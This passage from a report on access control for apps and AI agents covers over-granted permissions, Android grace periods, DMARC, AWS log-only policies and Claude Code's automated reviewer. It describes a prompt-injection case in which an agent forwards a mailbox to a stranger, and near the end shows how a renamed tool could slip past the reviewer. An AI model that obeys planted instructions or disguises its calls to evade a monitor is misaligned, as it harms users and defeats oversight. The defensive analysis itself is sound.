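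These figures may be somewhat too high, because code analysis can miss a permission that a program needs. The researchers removed the permissions their tool had marked as unnecessary from five applications, then ran all 31 functions in them. In a simulated cloud, 29 functions still worked as before, but on AWS only 21 did. If the removed permissions caused those failures, some of them were needed.

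The most extreme figure comes from workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site. These are scripts that automatically build and test software, for example whenever someone changes the code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 of them and classed 99.8% as over-privileged because they could change the code as well as read it. A few probably needed to change it, but the figure mainly shows that GitHub granted write access by default and almost nobody removed it. GitLab, a competitor, gave its own pipelines no write access unless a developer set up a key for it, so a service like this can work with the stricter default.

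### What researchers know about MCP servers

Measurements of MCP servers mostly cover what their tools can reach and who can call them, not whether the tools have more access than they need. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found 613 that used functions for accessing files. More used the network or the operating system. But a tool that edits documents has to access files, so these counts don't measure how much of the access was unnecessary.

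Some providers fail to control who can use their tools. In a pool of 640 internet-facing servers, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 687 tools that let anyone run system commands without logging in. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes a server that let anyone who connected query over 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names and addresses. Even an operator that fully restricts its own agent could depend on servers like these.

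*OAuthHub* (2026), a study of apps that connect to Google accounts, is closer to the mail agent's situation. It looked at 62 such apps from Google's marketplace and found that most requested more access than they needed. For example, a travel feature from Uber needs only the flight details in a user's email to arrange a ride on arrival, but it requests access to all of the user's emails. Google's permissions are too coarse for an app to request less, so even a careful developer would end up with an over-privileged app.

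### How people come to grant too much

Developers often don't know which permission they need. Felt and colleagues found that developers requested permissions whose names sounded relevant, or that protected a neighbouring function in the same part of Android. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% just opened the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. Other developers copied bad advice. One app requested a Wi-Fi permission to receive a system notification, and the third Google result for that notification included the false claim that the permission was required. Some apps still had permissions that their developers had needed only for testing.

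Some app developers were still confused about permissions long after Android changed how it asks users for them. Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) interviewed 19 developers for *Stuck in the Permissions With You*. Some were unsure what certain permissions covered, such as precise and approximate location, and sometimes requested several to avoid a crash. Others found that a library, a package of ready-made code, had added permissions they didn't expect. The developers knew that unnecessary requests could lose them users' trust, but they rarely removed a permission once it was in the app.

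When permissions are hard to get later, people have a reason to ask for too much at the start. In 2011, Android did not automatically update an app if the new version requested more permissions. Felt and colleagues pointed out that developers could avoid this by requesting permissions before they needed them. Default-deny can create the same incentive. If approving `forward_mailbox` takes a week, the administrator may get tired of the complaints and allow every tool from the mail server, so that the next new one works immediately.

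Access can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. A wildcard covers actions that the cloud provider adds later, just as a rule for a whole server covers tools the vendor adds later. Providers can also change their ready-made policies. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that in December 2021 AWS accidentally let one of its own policies read stored files. The policy was supposed to give AWS's support service access only to information about the files. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more access as they gain features but never give any up when those features are removed. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

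One shared policy for a whole application is also easier to write than a separate one for each part. Of the 789 cloud applications, 88.6% gave every function the same permissions, and only 6.6% set permissions solely for individual functions. In one task-management application, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. An operator creates the same problem by giving a mail agent, a calendar agent and a reporting agent a single list of allowed tools.

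### Fixing an "access denied" error

People notice a wrongful refusal, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected, but whoever fixes it may grant too much access. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often changed settings by trial and error until the problem went away. Shen, Shan and Zhou report in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* that 38.1% of the cases in the 2017 study ended with a fix that gave too much access. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to bring problems they can't solve, so the share is probably lower for routine errors.

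People naturally resort to trial and error when a message is uninformative. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a user could not download a video from a file server, and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The cause was a setting that blocked files whose names matched a certain pattern. The administrator didn't know this and tried several other changes, some of which opened the server to more people.

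To diagnose a refusal, an administrator needs to know who was refused, what they tried to do and which data they tried to reach. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that refusal messages often lacked these details. In the web server Apache, 89% of the messages did not identify who had been refused. Some refusals produced no message under the default settings. The missing details were usually available in the same part of the program, so developers could have included them with little work.

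The researchers built a tool that adds such details and tested the improved messages on 32 administrators, who worked on six real access problems. With the original messages, the administrators made 27 fixes that granted too much access. With the improved ones, they made one, and they found the cause in 64% less time on average. The test covered only six problems, and the improved messages pointed to the setting responsible, which may not always be possible. But the difference is very large for a change in wording, and suggests that many administrators grant too much access because they don't know what is causing the problem, rather than because they don't care about security.

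Clear error messages matter under default-deny because it produces refusals by design. If the manager's handover fails with the message "tool call failed", an administrator may set the whole mail server to "always allow". That would fix the handover but also allow every tool the vendor adds later. A more useful message would identify the employee, the mailbox, the `forward_mailbox` tool and the rule that blocked it, and offer to allow only that tool.

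Software can also show an administrator the consequences of a change before it takes effect. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) presents tests that list which requests a new setting would start to allow or refuse. The researchers applied the tests to 193 public configurations, found 168 vulnerabilities in 72 of them, and reported these to the maintainers. The maintainers confirmed 54 and fixed 44, which is about a quarter of the vulnerabilities reported but most of those confirmed.

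### Google Play's warning to developers

Google tried warning developers about excess permissions on a much larger scale. In August 2017, it began to warn developers whose app requested a permission that very few similar apps requested. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes the system and its effects. The warning appeared in a report that developers could see before they published a new version. If they ignored it and published anyway, it usually came back with the next version. This is a form of warn-and-allow, but the warning goes to the person who chose the permissions.

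Google could not reliably tell from an app's code whether it needed a permission, so it looked at what similar apps did. The store's own categories were too broad. "Travel", for example, includes both navigation apps, which need the user's location, and hotel-booking apps, which may not. Google instead trained a model on the words in each app's name, category and description, and on which other apps people clicked while looking at it. The model placed apps with similar functions close together in a mathematical space. The closest app to Gmail was another email app, at a distance of 0.41, while a messaging app was at 0.68 and a chess app at 0.85.

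Google compared each app with a peer group of about 150 to 200 similar apps. At first, it warned a developer only if fewer than 1% of the peers requested the same permission, and in September 2018 it raised this threshold to 3%. The warning listed the permission, the threshold and the number of similar apps that had stopped requesting it. It also stated that unnecessary permissions "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". Google advised developers who needed the permission to explain it to their users.

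By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps about 28,446 permissions, and developers had removed 5,725 (20%) of those permissions. Although 59% of the warned apps had dropped at least one permission since the warning, no more than 30% could have dropped one that Google had warned about, even if each of the 5,725 removals came from a different app. The rest of the 59% had dropped only permissions that the warnings hadn't mentioned.

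Some developers would also have removed permissions without a warning. Google compared the warned apps with two groups that received none:

| Group | Number of apps | Removed at least one permission | Permissions removed per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, no warning | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions, no warning | Over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

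The second group is the better comparison because its apps also had permissions that were rare among their peers. The warned apps were 14 percentage points more likely than the apps in this group to drop a permission. The warning may not explain all of this difference, since Google did not assign apps to the groups at random. The unwarned apps belonged to developers who didn't receive the pre-publication report, and developers who do get such reports may maintain their apps more carefully anyway.

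Still, the warning probably had some effect beyond the apps it concerned. About a quarter of the warned developers (3,758 of 15,645) also removed permissions from apps of theirs that had received no warning. Some of these removals would have happened anyway, but a developer who learns that one permission is unnecessary has a reason to check the rest.

### Why did developers respond?

The warning had several features that an employee's permission prompt lacks. It concerned a specific permission, compared the app with its peers, mentioned a possible downside for the developer and described a problem the developer could fix. Google didn't test removing each feature separately, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Peddinti and colleagues suggest such an experiment as future work.

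The comparison with peers probably helped because it partly made up for unclear documentation. A developer who is unsure whether an app needs a permission learns that nearly 200 similar apps work without it. However, the comparison works only when the excess is unusual. With a threshold of 3% and 200 peers, six similar apps requesting the same unnecessary permission would be enough to prevent a warning. This kind of comparison would not have flagged GitHub's workflows, because almost all of them had the same excess access.

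Developers had a selfish reason to act because their apps could lose visibility. An app developer who drops a permission may gain users, whereas an employee who reads prompts carefully does so mainly for the company's benefit. The developers Tahaei and colleagues interviewed also worried about their apps' reputation. An administrator who tightens an agent's permissions usually gets no such reward and may get complaints.

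Developers were also more likely to remove a permission they could do without. When Google warned about the permission to list the accounts on a phone, developers removed it in 65% of cases, compared with only 7% for the camera permission. Many apps with an unusual camera permission presumably had an unusual feature that used it. Developers could often refuse a permission that a library had added. Peddinti, Taft and colleagues (2020) note in *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* that the warning reminds developers they don't have to accept every permission a library requests.

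The warnings were also rare. Google set a strict threshold for them, partly so that developers wouldn't get used to ignoring them. The average warned developer was warned about fewer than two permissions in a year and a half, whereas someone supervising a coding agent may answer dozens of prompts in a day. Developers could also take their time. Only about 5% of the removals that followed a warning about the same permission happened within a day, and half took more than three months. That delay is fine for a permission an honest app doesn't use, but much too long for a tool that could leak a mailbox within days.

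### Blocking text messages and call logs by default

For the most sensitive data, Google restricted access instead of relying on a warning. In October 2018, it announced limits on which apps in its store could request access to text messages and call logs, and it enforced them in 2019. An app generally had to be the user's chosen app for texts or calls, or have an exception approved by Google. Every other app had to give up the permissions to stay in the store.

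Under the new rule, a developer who did nothing lost the permission, whereas ignoring the earlier warning had let them keep it, as happened with 80% of the permissions Google warned about. The rule also applied regardless of how common the permission was among similar apps, so it could address overuse across a whole category of apps.

A block also stops apps that have a good but unusual reason to request a permission. Google made its warning system highly tolerant of such apps because it could seldom be sure that a permission was unnecessary. For text messages and call logs, it accepted more wrongful refusals to reduce harmful grants. The same trade-off favoured default-deny for `forward_mailbox`. The two measures covered different permissions, so the 20% removal rate doesn't show how well a warning would have worked for text messages. But expecting a warning alone to remove most of the access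 to them would be very optimistic.

Google was also well placed to impose a block because it controlled the store, could name the permissions in advance and could review requests for exceptions. A company running agents controls its own permission system, but it can't list dangerous tools that its vendors haven't built yet. It would have to block all new tools by default and then review each one.

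### The rules that agent users write

Anthropic reports that 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had written at least one standing rule allowing shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts the programming language Python. That rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

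It isn't entirely clear what the two smaller figures are percentages of. If they are shares of all active users, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule allowed practically everything. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about half did, or roughly a quarter of all active users. Either way, very broad rules are common, and Anthropic reports that their use is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

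Most of these users aren't trying to give an agent control of their computer. A developer who wants the agent to run tests without asking could allow only `python run_tests.py`, but the agent keeps writing scripts with new names, and each one causes another prompt. Allowing `Bash(python:*)` stops the prompts. Nothing then alerts the developer that the rule is too broad, just as nothing alerted the administrators whose fixes granted too much access.

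People also copy rules from others. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a settings file that allows every shell command, then blocks web tools such as `curl` and turns on a sandbox. A Python script could do the same job as `curl`, so much of the protection comes from the sandbox. Someone who copies only the list of allowed commands, because it stops the permission prompts, gets all of the access without the blocks or the sandbox.

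A product can make a narrow rule as easy to choose as a broad one. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses a dictionary of about 130 commands to determine how much an "always allow" answer covers. If a user approves a `git commit` command, which saves changes to a project's history, the resulting rule covers `git commit` but not other Git commands (*Harness Engineering*, 2026). Approving the broader rule would also take one click. The design is promising, but nobody has measured whether OpenCode's users end up with narrower permissions overall. OpenCode also allows most actions inside a project by default, so many commands never require approval.

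Developers do try to restrict their agents, but often in a form that the software can't enforce. In Claude Code, they can write instructions in ordinary language in a file called `CLAUDE.md`. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 of these files and identified 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can enforce "Never run `npm publish`" by blocking the command, but it can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because no built-in control can recognise a secret in the code. The model may follow such a rule anyway, but developers have no indication of which rules the software could enforce.

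Yan's method missed about a third of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to those it found. It also checked whether a suitable control existed, not whether the developer had turned it on, so the share of written rules that the software enforced is probably even lower.

An administrator may have trouble finding out how much access staff have given their agents. Claude Code stores a user's saved approvals in a local file that isn't shared with the team, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Shared files rarely include permission settings. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched 10,008 public code repositories with agent configuration files and found explicit permission settings in fewer than 1%, a figure it treats as only indicative. A company that reviewed only its shared settings could easily miss unusual access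 that staff had approved.

While its automated reviewer is on, Anthropic's Claude Code suspends any allow rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the reviewer. The rule stays in the user's settings and applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

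## What happens during a grace period?

Permissions tend to stay as they were first set. An operator can announce a grace period to try to prevent this, fixing a date when warnings become blocks. Similar schemes for phones, websites and email have a mixed record. Without an end date, between half and three quarters of the websites and email domains that researchers measured had not gone beyond warnings. When Google set a date for Android apps, many developers complied, but the date did not apply to abandoned apps, and makers of spyware outside Google's store could ignore it.

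### What the log shows

The log from a grace period lets an administrator write rules for new tools before default-deny interrupts anybody's work, but it contains less information about tools that people seldom use. Suppose the company hands over a mailbox six times a year, at random times. The chance of at least one handover is about 21% in a 14-day grace period and about 77% in a 90-day one. A short grace period will therefore record the tools that people use every day but miss most of the rarely used ones, which default-deny will then block the first time someone needs them. A longer grace period produces a better log, but it lets new tools run unchecked for longer.

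A log also records that someone used a tool, but not whether they should have. Thursday's theft would leave much the same entry as Tuesday's handover, with the same tool but a different address. If nobody checks the address, the theft looks like further evidence that staff need the tool.

The other danger is that the warnings never become blocks. Enforcement brings complaints, so delaying it another month is always easier.

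### Android's first two years without a deadline

Android 6.0 introduced runtime permissions in October 2015, but only for apps whose developers had opted in. Every Android app declares which version of Android it was built for, called its target version. Apps that targeted 6.0 or later had to request sensitive permissions during use. An app with an older target still received all its permissions at installation, even on a new phone, and its developer could keep adding features and fixing bugs without changing the target.

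Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, point out that Microsoft in 2007 and Apple in 2012 were stricter than Google and made all apps follow comparable changes at once. They attribute Google's grace period to the wide variety of Android hardware.

The grace period has been described as a three-year window, but developers had no published end date for the first two years. Google announced one in December 2017 in *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come* (Cunningham, 2017). Measurements from before then show what developers do when a grace period has no announced end date.

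The clearest of these comes from *Intra-Library Collusion* (Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic, 2017), which examined about 15,000 apps with more than a million downloads each. Roughly a year and a half after Android 6.0 came out, about 40% of the apps supported runtime permissions. About 38% had not switched even though their developers had updated them since the release, with the latest update coming almost a year after it on average. The remaining 22% or so had not been updated since the release.

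Taylor and colleagues concluded that many developers had little incentive to switch. The researchers expected less popular apps to be further behind but did not measure them.

### Did developers wait so that they could keep collecting data?

Some developers had an innocent reason to wait. *DPerm* (2017), which presents a tool to help developers switch apps to runtime permissions, notes that the switch took considerable work. The app had to request each permission at a suitable moment and keep running if the user refused.

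Mayya and Viswanathan tested whether some developers were also protecting their access to data. From April 2016 to March 2018, they kept about 13,600 popular apps installed on simulated phones, updated them every month, and recorded each app's target version and permissions. They then grouped apps with similar functions and counted a permission as essential for a group if more than 75% of its apps requested it. By this measure, location is essential for navigation apps, but the call log is not.

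Apps that requested a higher proportion of sensitive permissions took longer to switch to Android 6.0. Two findings suggest that this wasn't just because they had more code to rewrite. Essential and non-essential permissions require the same rewriting, but only the non-essential ones had a measurable effect on the delay. And the apps that were slow to adopt Android 6.0 had not been slow to adopt Android 5, which placed no such limits on their access to data. The permissions associated with delay were mostly ones an app can use without the owner noticing, such as text messages, call logs, the microphone and precise location.

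This is good evidence that some developers delayed switching to avoid the prompts, though it does not show how many. Neglect also played a part, since apps with fewer than a million downloads and apps without recent updates were slower to switch. The later *Management Science* version of *Delaying Informed Consent* also reports that apps with advertising were more likely to delay.

After switching, apps requested about 6% fewer non-essential permissions than similar apps that had not switched, while their essential permissions stayed the same. Presumably some developers dropped requests they expected users to refuse.

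Delay also hurt developers. In the 2019 analysis the effect was tiny, with switching raising an app's average rating by only about 0.004 stars. The published version reports a significant loss of downloads as well as ratings, which frequent updates only partly offset. NYU Stern's *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, a summary of the research, attributes this to Google's store making apps with old targets less visible and to users increasingly noticing when an app gave them no chance to refuse a permission. Such penalties give developers a reason to hurry only if they know about them, and the summary recommends communicating them clearly.

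### What the deadline changed

Google gave developers eight to eleven months' notice. New apps had to target Android 8.0 or later from August 2018, and updates to existing apps had to do so from November. Any app that met this rule also had to use runtime permissions.

Over 150,000 apps added support for runtime permissions during 2018, according to *Expanding target API level requirements in 2019* (Cunningham, 2019). The store listed more than two million apps at around that time. Google did not publish a monthly breakdown or a figure for 2017, so nobody outside the company can tell how many developers switched early in the year, how many waited until the last weeks, or how many would have switched that year anyway.

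*Scalable Online Vetting of Android Apps for Measuring Declared SDK Versions* (2019) examined 22,687 apps with over a million installations each, collected in November 2018, the month of the second deadline. The most common targets were Android 8.0 and 8.1, so many developers were up to date. But about 20% of the apps targeted versions older than Android 4.4, and considerable numbers targeted 4.4 or 5. At least a fifth of these popular apps therefore still received their permissions at installation, three years after Android 6.0.

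Google's rule applied only when a developer published a new app or an update, so an app that received no more updates could stay in the store with its old target. In December 2019, the same researchers rechecked 8,359 of the apps they had studied, all of which had faults related to their declared versions. Developers had updated 66% of these apps during the year. Another 20% were still in the store without an update that year, and 14% were no longer there. These apps may be more neglected than most, because the researchers had selected them for their faults.

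It also did nothing about spyware from other sources. Cunningham reports that more than 95% of the spyware Google detected outside its store deliberately targeted a version of Android older than 6.0, which let it avoid runtime permissions even on recent phones. In August 2019, Google began to warn people who tried to install apps with outdated targets. It didn't block apps with targets older than 6.0 until Android 14, in 2023. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, those already on a phone stayed there when the owner upgraded to Android 14. Bayton, a guide for people who manage company phones, notes that Android 15 raised the minimum target to Android 7.0 and that Android 16 kept it there.

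The underlying weakness is that an app's developer decides which rules the app has to follow, and this is still true in some cases on Android. *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (2026) describes a component that checks permissions only for apps that target Android 12 or later, so a hostile app can avoid the check by declaring an older target. According to the study, tying new rules to the target version keeps older apps working, and the only problem is letting a possible attacker choose the version.

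A grace period for agent tools could have the same flaw. If every new tool gets its own 14 days, a dishonest vendor can withdraw a harmful tool on the thirteenth day and offer it again under another name. An operator can prevent this by ending the grace period for all tools on the same date and blocking new tools by default after that.

### Opting out of scoped storage

Android's next big restriction on apps was scoped storage, introduced in Android 10. Until then, apps with the storage permission could read and change files throughout the phone's shared storage. Scoped storage was intended to confine each app to its own folder and make it share files through designated channels. *PolyScope* (2020), which presents a tool for analysing Android's access rules, explains that Android 10 did not fully enforce this. To ease the transition, developers could keep the old access, known as legacy storage,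 by adding a line to the app's settings file.

The opt-out was temporary, but some apps could keep it for longer. A comment in a copy of Android's code hosted by e Foundation, which maintains a version of the system, lists the ways an app could still opt out. It could target a version before Android 10, or target Android 10 and request legacy storage. An app with a newer target could keep its old access if the phone's owner was upgrading from a copy that had already opted out.

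No study seems to have measured how quickly apps in Google's store stopped using legacy storage. A later paper on the same tool, *PolyScope* (2023), counted pre-installed apps on three phone models, each running Android 11 and then Android 12. Legacy apps made up between 7% and 18% of the total. Samsung's Galaxy S20 had 44 of them under both versions, so an extra year did not reduce the number.

Even a few apps that keep legacy access can do a lot of damage. The OnePlus 8T briefly kept its system updates in a folder that legacy apps could write to. The researchers found that an untrusted app with legacy access could replace the update file before installation, which might give an attacker full control of the phone. They also calculated that if every app lost legacy access, the number of apps able to attack others through shared storage would fall by 36% to 74%, depending on the phone. An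 agent operator that has moved nine tenths of its tools to default-deny may therefore still have much of its original risk.

### Warnings that nobody has to turn into blocks

Websites and email have warn-only modes with no deadline. A website can send browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists where a page may load scripts and other material from. If an attacker inserts a script from an unlisted source into the page, the browser blocks it. In report-only mode, the browser runs everything and reports what the policy would have blocked, so the owner can correct the list before enforcing it.

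*Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) summarises research that used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018. The research found that 56% never switched from report-only mode to enforcement, presumably counting only the sites that had tried report-only mode.

The summary gives no reasons. A strict policy can break a site's own advertising, payment forms or visitor statistics, and most sites keep adding these, so the reports may never stop. Some site owners may also have wanted only the reports.

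Email has a similar mechanism called DMARC. The owner of an internet domain publishes a policy for how receiving mail servers should treat messages that seem to be forged in the domain's name. The policy can be "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (send them to the spam folder) or "reject" (refuse them). Owners are supposed to begin with "none", find all the legitimate services that send mail on their behalf, and then tighten the policy.

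*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found valid DMARC records for 30,594 of the domains of the million most popular websites in January 2017. Of these, 76% had a policy of "none", 10% had "quarantine" and 14% had "reject". *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found much more enforcement among domains with a record. Roughly 3% of the domains in its survey had one, and of those, 50% had a policy of "none", 11% had "quarantine" and 37% had "reject".

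The two studies cover different sets of domains, and neither followed the same domains over time, so we can't conclude that half of the owners who had been at "none" moved on within five years. The later survey may, for instance, include many unused domains, whose owners can choose "reject" without any risk of losing mail. Some of the domains at "none" may also have started there only the week before.

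For DMARC, there is evidence about owners' reasons. People interviewed for *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) said that owners were afraid of blocking legitimate mail. One suggested that owners "may fear that they've forgotten something" and that their own mistake would get their email rejected. Another thought that big businesses were still testing.

The interviews also show that administrators can turn a block back into a warning. The receiving server makes the final decision, and some administrators did not enforce strict policies because senders so often made mistakes in their settings. Retrieving a message from the spam folder was easier than getting the sender to correct the record. The administrator of a mail agent could similarly put a blocked tool back on warnings each time someone complains.

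### Deadlines, extensions and who pays for delay

The table compares these cases. The last column gives the share of apps, websites or domains that had moved to the stricter setting when researchers measured them.

| Case | End date | How to put it off | Who is harmed by delay | Share that had moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime permissions, about early 2017 | None announced | Keep the old target | Phone users | About 40% of popular apps |
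| Runtime permissions, November 2018 | August and November 2018 | Stop updating the app | Phone users | At most 80% of popular apps |
| Scoped storage, Android 11 and 12 | Depended on target version | Opt-outs, one of which survived upgrades | Phone users | 82–93% of pre-installed apps on three models |
| Content Security Policy, 2012–2018 | None | Do nothing | Visitors to the site | At most 44% of sites |
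| DMARC, January 2017 | None | Do nothing | People who receive forged mail | 24% of domains with a valid record |
| DMARC, 2022 survey | None | Do nothing | People who receive forged mail | 48% of domains with a record |

The best-supported conclusion is that many participants stay on warnings when the warning period has no end date. This holds for apps, websites and email, which have little in common technically, and in each case the stricter setting was available and free to use.

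The evidence that a deadline fixes this is weaker. The cases with an end date appear to have higher shares, but the 80% for runtime permissions is only an upper limit, and the scoped storage figure covers apps that phone makers chose and preinstalled. Developers also had other reasons to target newer versions of Android, such as new features. Nobody has given some developers a deadline and others none, which would be the best way to measure its effect. Still, a rule that stopped developers from publishing updates probably had some effect on those who wanted to publish them.

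The data can't show whether extensions do harm. Explicit opt-outs were most common for scoped storage, which also had the highest share of apps that had moved, but this probably reflects which apps the researchers counted.

Comparing the cases also cannot show whether people delay because others bear the harm, since others bore most of it in every case. The only direct evidence comes from Android, where developers whose apps had the most non-essential access to lose were slower to give it up. A company that runs agents is in a somewhat better position, because a leaked mailbox would harm the company itself. But the administrator who has to turn on the block would not bear most of that harm.

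### Log-only modes for agents

Agent operators can already run policies in a warn-only mode. AWS offers one in Policy, a feature of its agent platform Bedrock AgentCore that became generally available in March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the operator's rules, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The normal mode is default-deny, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

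AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings with the same name but very different effects. One puts the whole policy engine into log-only mode, so the gateway records what each decision would have been but lets every call through, including calls to tools the company has expressly forbidden. This exemption is much broader than a grace period for new tools because it also stops enforcing the rules for old ones.

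The operator can instead put a single rule into log-only mode while the others stay active. The gateway evaluates that rule on every call but ignores the result. Only an active rule can permit a call, so a log-only rule can't let an unmapped tool run.

The company could therefore get some of the benefits of a grace period without the exposure. It could write a log-only rule that permits `forward_mailbox` for addresses within the company. The tool would stay blocked, while AWS's software counted the calls that the rule would have allowed. After a month, the administrator would know how often the agent had tried to forward a mailbox to a colleague. This works only if the agent still sees the tool and tries to call it. The manager would also still have to do Tuesday's handover by hand.

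A company that wants new tools to run at first could probably build a grace period from two rules. One active rule would permit every tool, and one log-only rule would forbid any tool not on an approved list. Any rules against particular tools would stay in force throughout. The administrator would end the grace period by making the second rule active, which takes a single command.

It is hard to decide when to do that. AWS suggests tracking how many calls would have had a different outcome if a log-only rule had been enforced, because "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic". That is a sensible test for a rule that should never affect normal work. For a rule against unapproved tools, the count may never reach zero, because vendors keep adding tools, agents keep trying them, and an attacker's calls are counted too. An administrator who waits for zero could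 wait for years, as the owners of many websites apparently did.

For rules that depend on a model's confidence score, AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of real traffic and classifying a sample of the logged requests by hand before choosing a threshold. Reviewing logged calls by hand would also help with new tools. A person who reads ten calls to `forward_mailbox` might notice the one that forwarded mail to a stranger, which a count of the calls would not reveal.

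In *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, AWS advises customers to test policies in log-only mode before enforcing them, so that they don't accidentally block legitimate work. New rules are active by default, so nobody ends up in log-only mode by forgetting a setting. But the instructions for log-only mode mention no time limit, and a customer can return an active rule to log-only at any time. Anyone who wants log-only mode to end on a particular day has to arrange that separately.

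Neither AWS nor independent researchers seem to have published figures on how many customers use log-only mode, how long they stay in it or how many later enforce their rules. AWS's software records each rule's mode, so the company could presumably calculate these figures without a new study.

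## What works better than asking every time?

Automated review has the strongest evidence of any alternative to asking a person about every call. In tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned, its reviewer blocked 83% to 94% of dangerous actions, far more than most people do. Limiting an agent to the access its task needs suits unknown tools better than automated review does, but there is little evidence of how well it works in practice. Clearer approval requests noticeably improve people's decisions, but not enough to make those decisions reliable. A system that predicts people's answers saves them time but also repeats their mistakes.

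### Predicting the person's answer

If people's answers are consistent, software can learn them and answer on their behalf. Wijesekera and colleagues tried this on phones in 2017, and knowing which apps were on screen helped predict the answers. An agent working through a mail server has no screen like this, so a predictor for agents needs other clues.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a certain tool, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no that applied only once.

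The researchers then combined two ways of predicting people's answers. A language model received each person's age range, education, gender, experience with AI, attitude to privacy and earlier decisions. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, predicted each person's answers from the choices of people who had answered similarly. The language model also received the most confident of these predictions, then made its own prediction with a confidence score.

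The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people refused to share and withheld 14.8% of the data they allowed. People allowed 69% of the requests in the data, so allowing every request would have been correct 69% of the time. The system's accuracy was 66.9% when it had no earlier decisions from a person, slightly worse than allowing every request, and rose to 77.7% when it had between one and four.

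The system can leave the decision to the person when its confidence is low. With a strict confidence threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of requests. The person would still have to make about three quarters of the decisions, presumably including most of the difficult ones.

Accuracy also depended on the type of data. The system was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but right only 59% of the time about payment details. In most of those errors, it withheld details that people would have shared, which is annoying but safe. For social tools, it would have shared 23% of the data that people refused to share. The system may be somewhat less accurate in everyday use, because the researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, where people had presumably made up their minds.

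A more basic weakness is that an accurate predictor reproduces users' bad decisions. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data the assistant did not need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach. A predictor of their decisions with the error rates above would save them many prompts, but it would block about 57% of the overreach if its errors were spread evenly, so they would be no safer.

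An assistant can also turn one answer into a general rule. UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* describes Janus, a framework for exploring ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. Its developers used it to evaluate six designs for a permission assistant. According to Yan, Janus includes an assistant that generalizes in this way, and tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. After the manager approves Tuesday's handover, for example, such an assistant could propose "allow `forward_mailbox`" or "allow forwarding to colleagues". Both rules fit that approval, but only the second would stop Thursday's theft. Tests with simulated users can't show how often real people would notice the difference.

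### A second model that reviews each call

An automated reviewer judges the action instead of predicting the user's answer. Anthropic calls the one in Claude Code "auto mode". It became the built-in starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit project files without a review, since users can inspect and reverse the edits. Shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools go to the reviewer unless one of the user's narrower rules allows them. So if a vendor adds a tool to an MCP server, the reviewer checks calls to it even if nobody has written a rule for it.

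The review has two stages. First, a model quickly decides whether to allow the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same information again, reasons step by step, and either confirms the block or lets the action run. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as sending internal data outside or causing irreversible loss. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

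The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removed the results because attackers plant instructions there. This would work well for the mail agent. On Tuesday, the reviewer would see the manager's request for a handover, followed by a matching call. On Thursday, it would see a request about something else, followed by a call that sends a whole mailbox to a stranger. It could detect the mismatch without seeing the stranger's message.

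However, a call shows a tool's name and inputs, not what the tool's code does. If a vendor renamed `forward_mailbox` to `tidy_inbox` and hid the outside address in the code, the call would look harmless.

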